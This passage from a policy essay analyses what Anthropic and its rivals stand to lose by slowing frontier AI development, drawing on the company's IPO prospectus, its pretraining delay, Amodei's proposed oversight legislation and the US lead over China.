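Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November. The prospectus it had to file beforehand is the most direct evidence of what a specialised developer could lose by slowing down. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic earns "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, and more than 80 percent of its sales in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A long delay would quickly hurt a developer with such a short product cycle. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

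CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic must also make many of its payments for computing power however much it uses. Estimates of the total depend on whether they include conditional and cancellable deals. Yeni Şafak gives at least $417 billion, while The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) cites a tally of up to $807 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

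A short delay is nevertheless unlikely to endanger Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and cites an estimate of $450 billion in computing payments over seven to ten years. If these payments were spread evenly, its savings alone would cover two to three years. Anthropic could also use its computers to serve customers while a training run is postponed.

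The prospectus does not include a figure for what Anthropic would lose if an agreement to slow down collapsed, so one can only infer whether each fact raises or lowers that loss. The company's fixed computing payments probably lower it by making a slowdown less profitable. Mowshowitz, however, reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. An agreement that slowed everyone would reduce that danger, which increases Anthropic's loss from a collapse.

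A disaster would be worse still. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. A company that sells only AI would probably lose most of its value afterwards.

Anthropic could also lose some of its staff if it broke a pledge. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to give this reason to the companies they turned down. If he is right about their motives, abandoning such a practice would make hiring harder. This is a revocation cost, though nobody outside the company can say how large it is.

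Anthropic's unusual structure affects the pressure to break a promise. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others affected by its conduct and the goal of developing AI responsibly. The seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust of financially disinterested members generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. Investors would therefore find it hard to stop a delay they disliked, and equally hard to hold the founders to a delay the founders wanted to end.

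### What its rivals stand to lose

Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, and Google also rents out computing power. This other income does not by itself mean they have less to lose from a race, as the example of B's parent company showed. But they may expect to keep more of their value after an AI disaster than a specialised developer would, which would make them more willing to race. No public document confirms this.

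Google's position is also less simple because it owns shares in Anthropic and sells it computing power. If Google outpaced Anthropic, it would gain customers but might lose money on its shares and later on its contracts. SpaceX also sells computing power to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and many people believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft.

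The ties between SpaceX and Anthropic resemble Williamson's hostages, since each company would lose something valuable if the other failed. They give SpaceX a reason to want Anthropic to survive, but not necessarily a reason to pace its AI development, because Anthropic pays for the computers either way.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, depends mainly on AI, but it has postponed its own listing until 2027. Altman's reason was that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A private company does avoid daily judgment by stock market investors. It also publishes no prospectus, so its rivals know less about what a slowdown would cost it.

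Which company has the most to lose also depends on who is ahead, and that changes often. In the autumn, Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. By 18 November, Google was claiming first place on an index of coding agents. None of these companies is therefore permanently A or B, and a developer that signs an agreement while behind may be ahead when it has to decide whether to keep it.

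### Did the delay happen, and did it cost much?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay had happened. The company never published the original date and does not have to announce when pretraining begins. The same objection applies to the 14-day wait, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and Amodei has not said that anyone will check the records.

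There is better evidence that Anthropic delayed pretraining than that it will wait. Its prospectus had already disclosed that it postponed pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed. But the prospectus is evidence only of what Anthropic had done, and does not bind the company to wait until January or any later date. Embedded evaluators could confirm both the delay and the wait if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

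Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead at stake were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates a much smaller effect. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic applied it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

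Both may be right, because they measure different things. A model that arrives six weeks late can cost its developer sales even if the technology as a whole hardly slows. The cost to Anthropic is the relevant evidence of its sincerity, since an insincere developer could copy a cheap gesture, but Lifland's estimate is more relevant to safety.

Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether investors saw a cost in the delay. The shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but a major index provider was adding them to its indexes that day, so index funds had to buy them. Investors had also known about the delay since October.

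Anthropic has made sacrifices that look larger. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead. It also refused to lift its restrictions on military use, which led to an open conflict with the government. That conflict is evidence that the company will sometimes accept serious losses to keep its own rules, although those rules concerned how customers use its models rather than how fast it builds them.

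### Why the companies ask for a law

Amodei's second essay calls for legislation with five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models.
- Every leading developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
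- A much more capable model could not help to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this period.
- The authorities could block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards.

Like B's bond, a legal penalty could deter the developer with the least to lose from a breakdown. A law would also protect a cautious company from rivals that refuse to join. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's similar view that shared standards should keep careful developers from being at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

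Altman has put more weight on acting first. In September he said that developers didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, though he welcomed a federal framework. Amodei thought that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support. A company that insists on a law before it slows down is making a pledge conditional on Congress acting, rather than on a rival acting.

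The companies' private lobbying has not always matched their public proposals. In October *Politico* reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, but an Anthropic policy official soon promised to revise that part. By the end of November, Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this and Amodei's position that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from paying for harm caused by its negligence.

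### Would the rules protect the companies that propose them?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that the company's leaders were sincere and that the dispute reflected a real disagreement about the technology. In September 2026 Sacks, who had since left the government, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture".

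Anthropic's delay partly answers that challenge, because no law required it. But the economic objection remains even if the pledges are sincere. Testing, evaluators and a wait of up to 90 days cost about the same for any company near the frontier, and a newcomer has far less money to cover them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, warns that established companies would write the rules and then shut others out. He also complains that Amodei has a plan for making AI behave but none for the officials who could switch it off.

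Amodei's proposal reduces the first problem by covering only developers at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small companies, but it still burdens a company trying to reach the frontier. Subsidising newcomers' audits could ease that burden. Exempting newcomers altogether would defeat the purpose, because a powerful model is no safer when a small company builds it. On the second problem, Lifland expects decisions to be contested whoever makes them, but he would rather leave them to the government than trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own profits.

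### The lead over China

A U.S. law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei acknowledged in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. He now estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. He wants to preserve it through export controls on chips while seeking limited agreements with China. He thinks slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

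Lifland estimates that making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model in AI research would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If China kept its present speed, the delay would use up about 30 to 80 percent of the lead. By this rough estimate, the proposal fits within Amodei's limit, but it could leave little room for anything stricter.

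Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

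Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His disagreement with supporters of a pause depends on how long it will take to make advanced AI safe and how the Chinese government would respond to an American pause, neither of which either side can establish yet. A pause might reassure China if it sees a race as ruinous for itself, but China could use the pause to catch up if it expects to lose little from a race.
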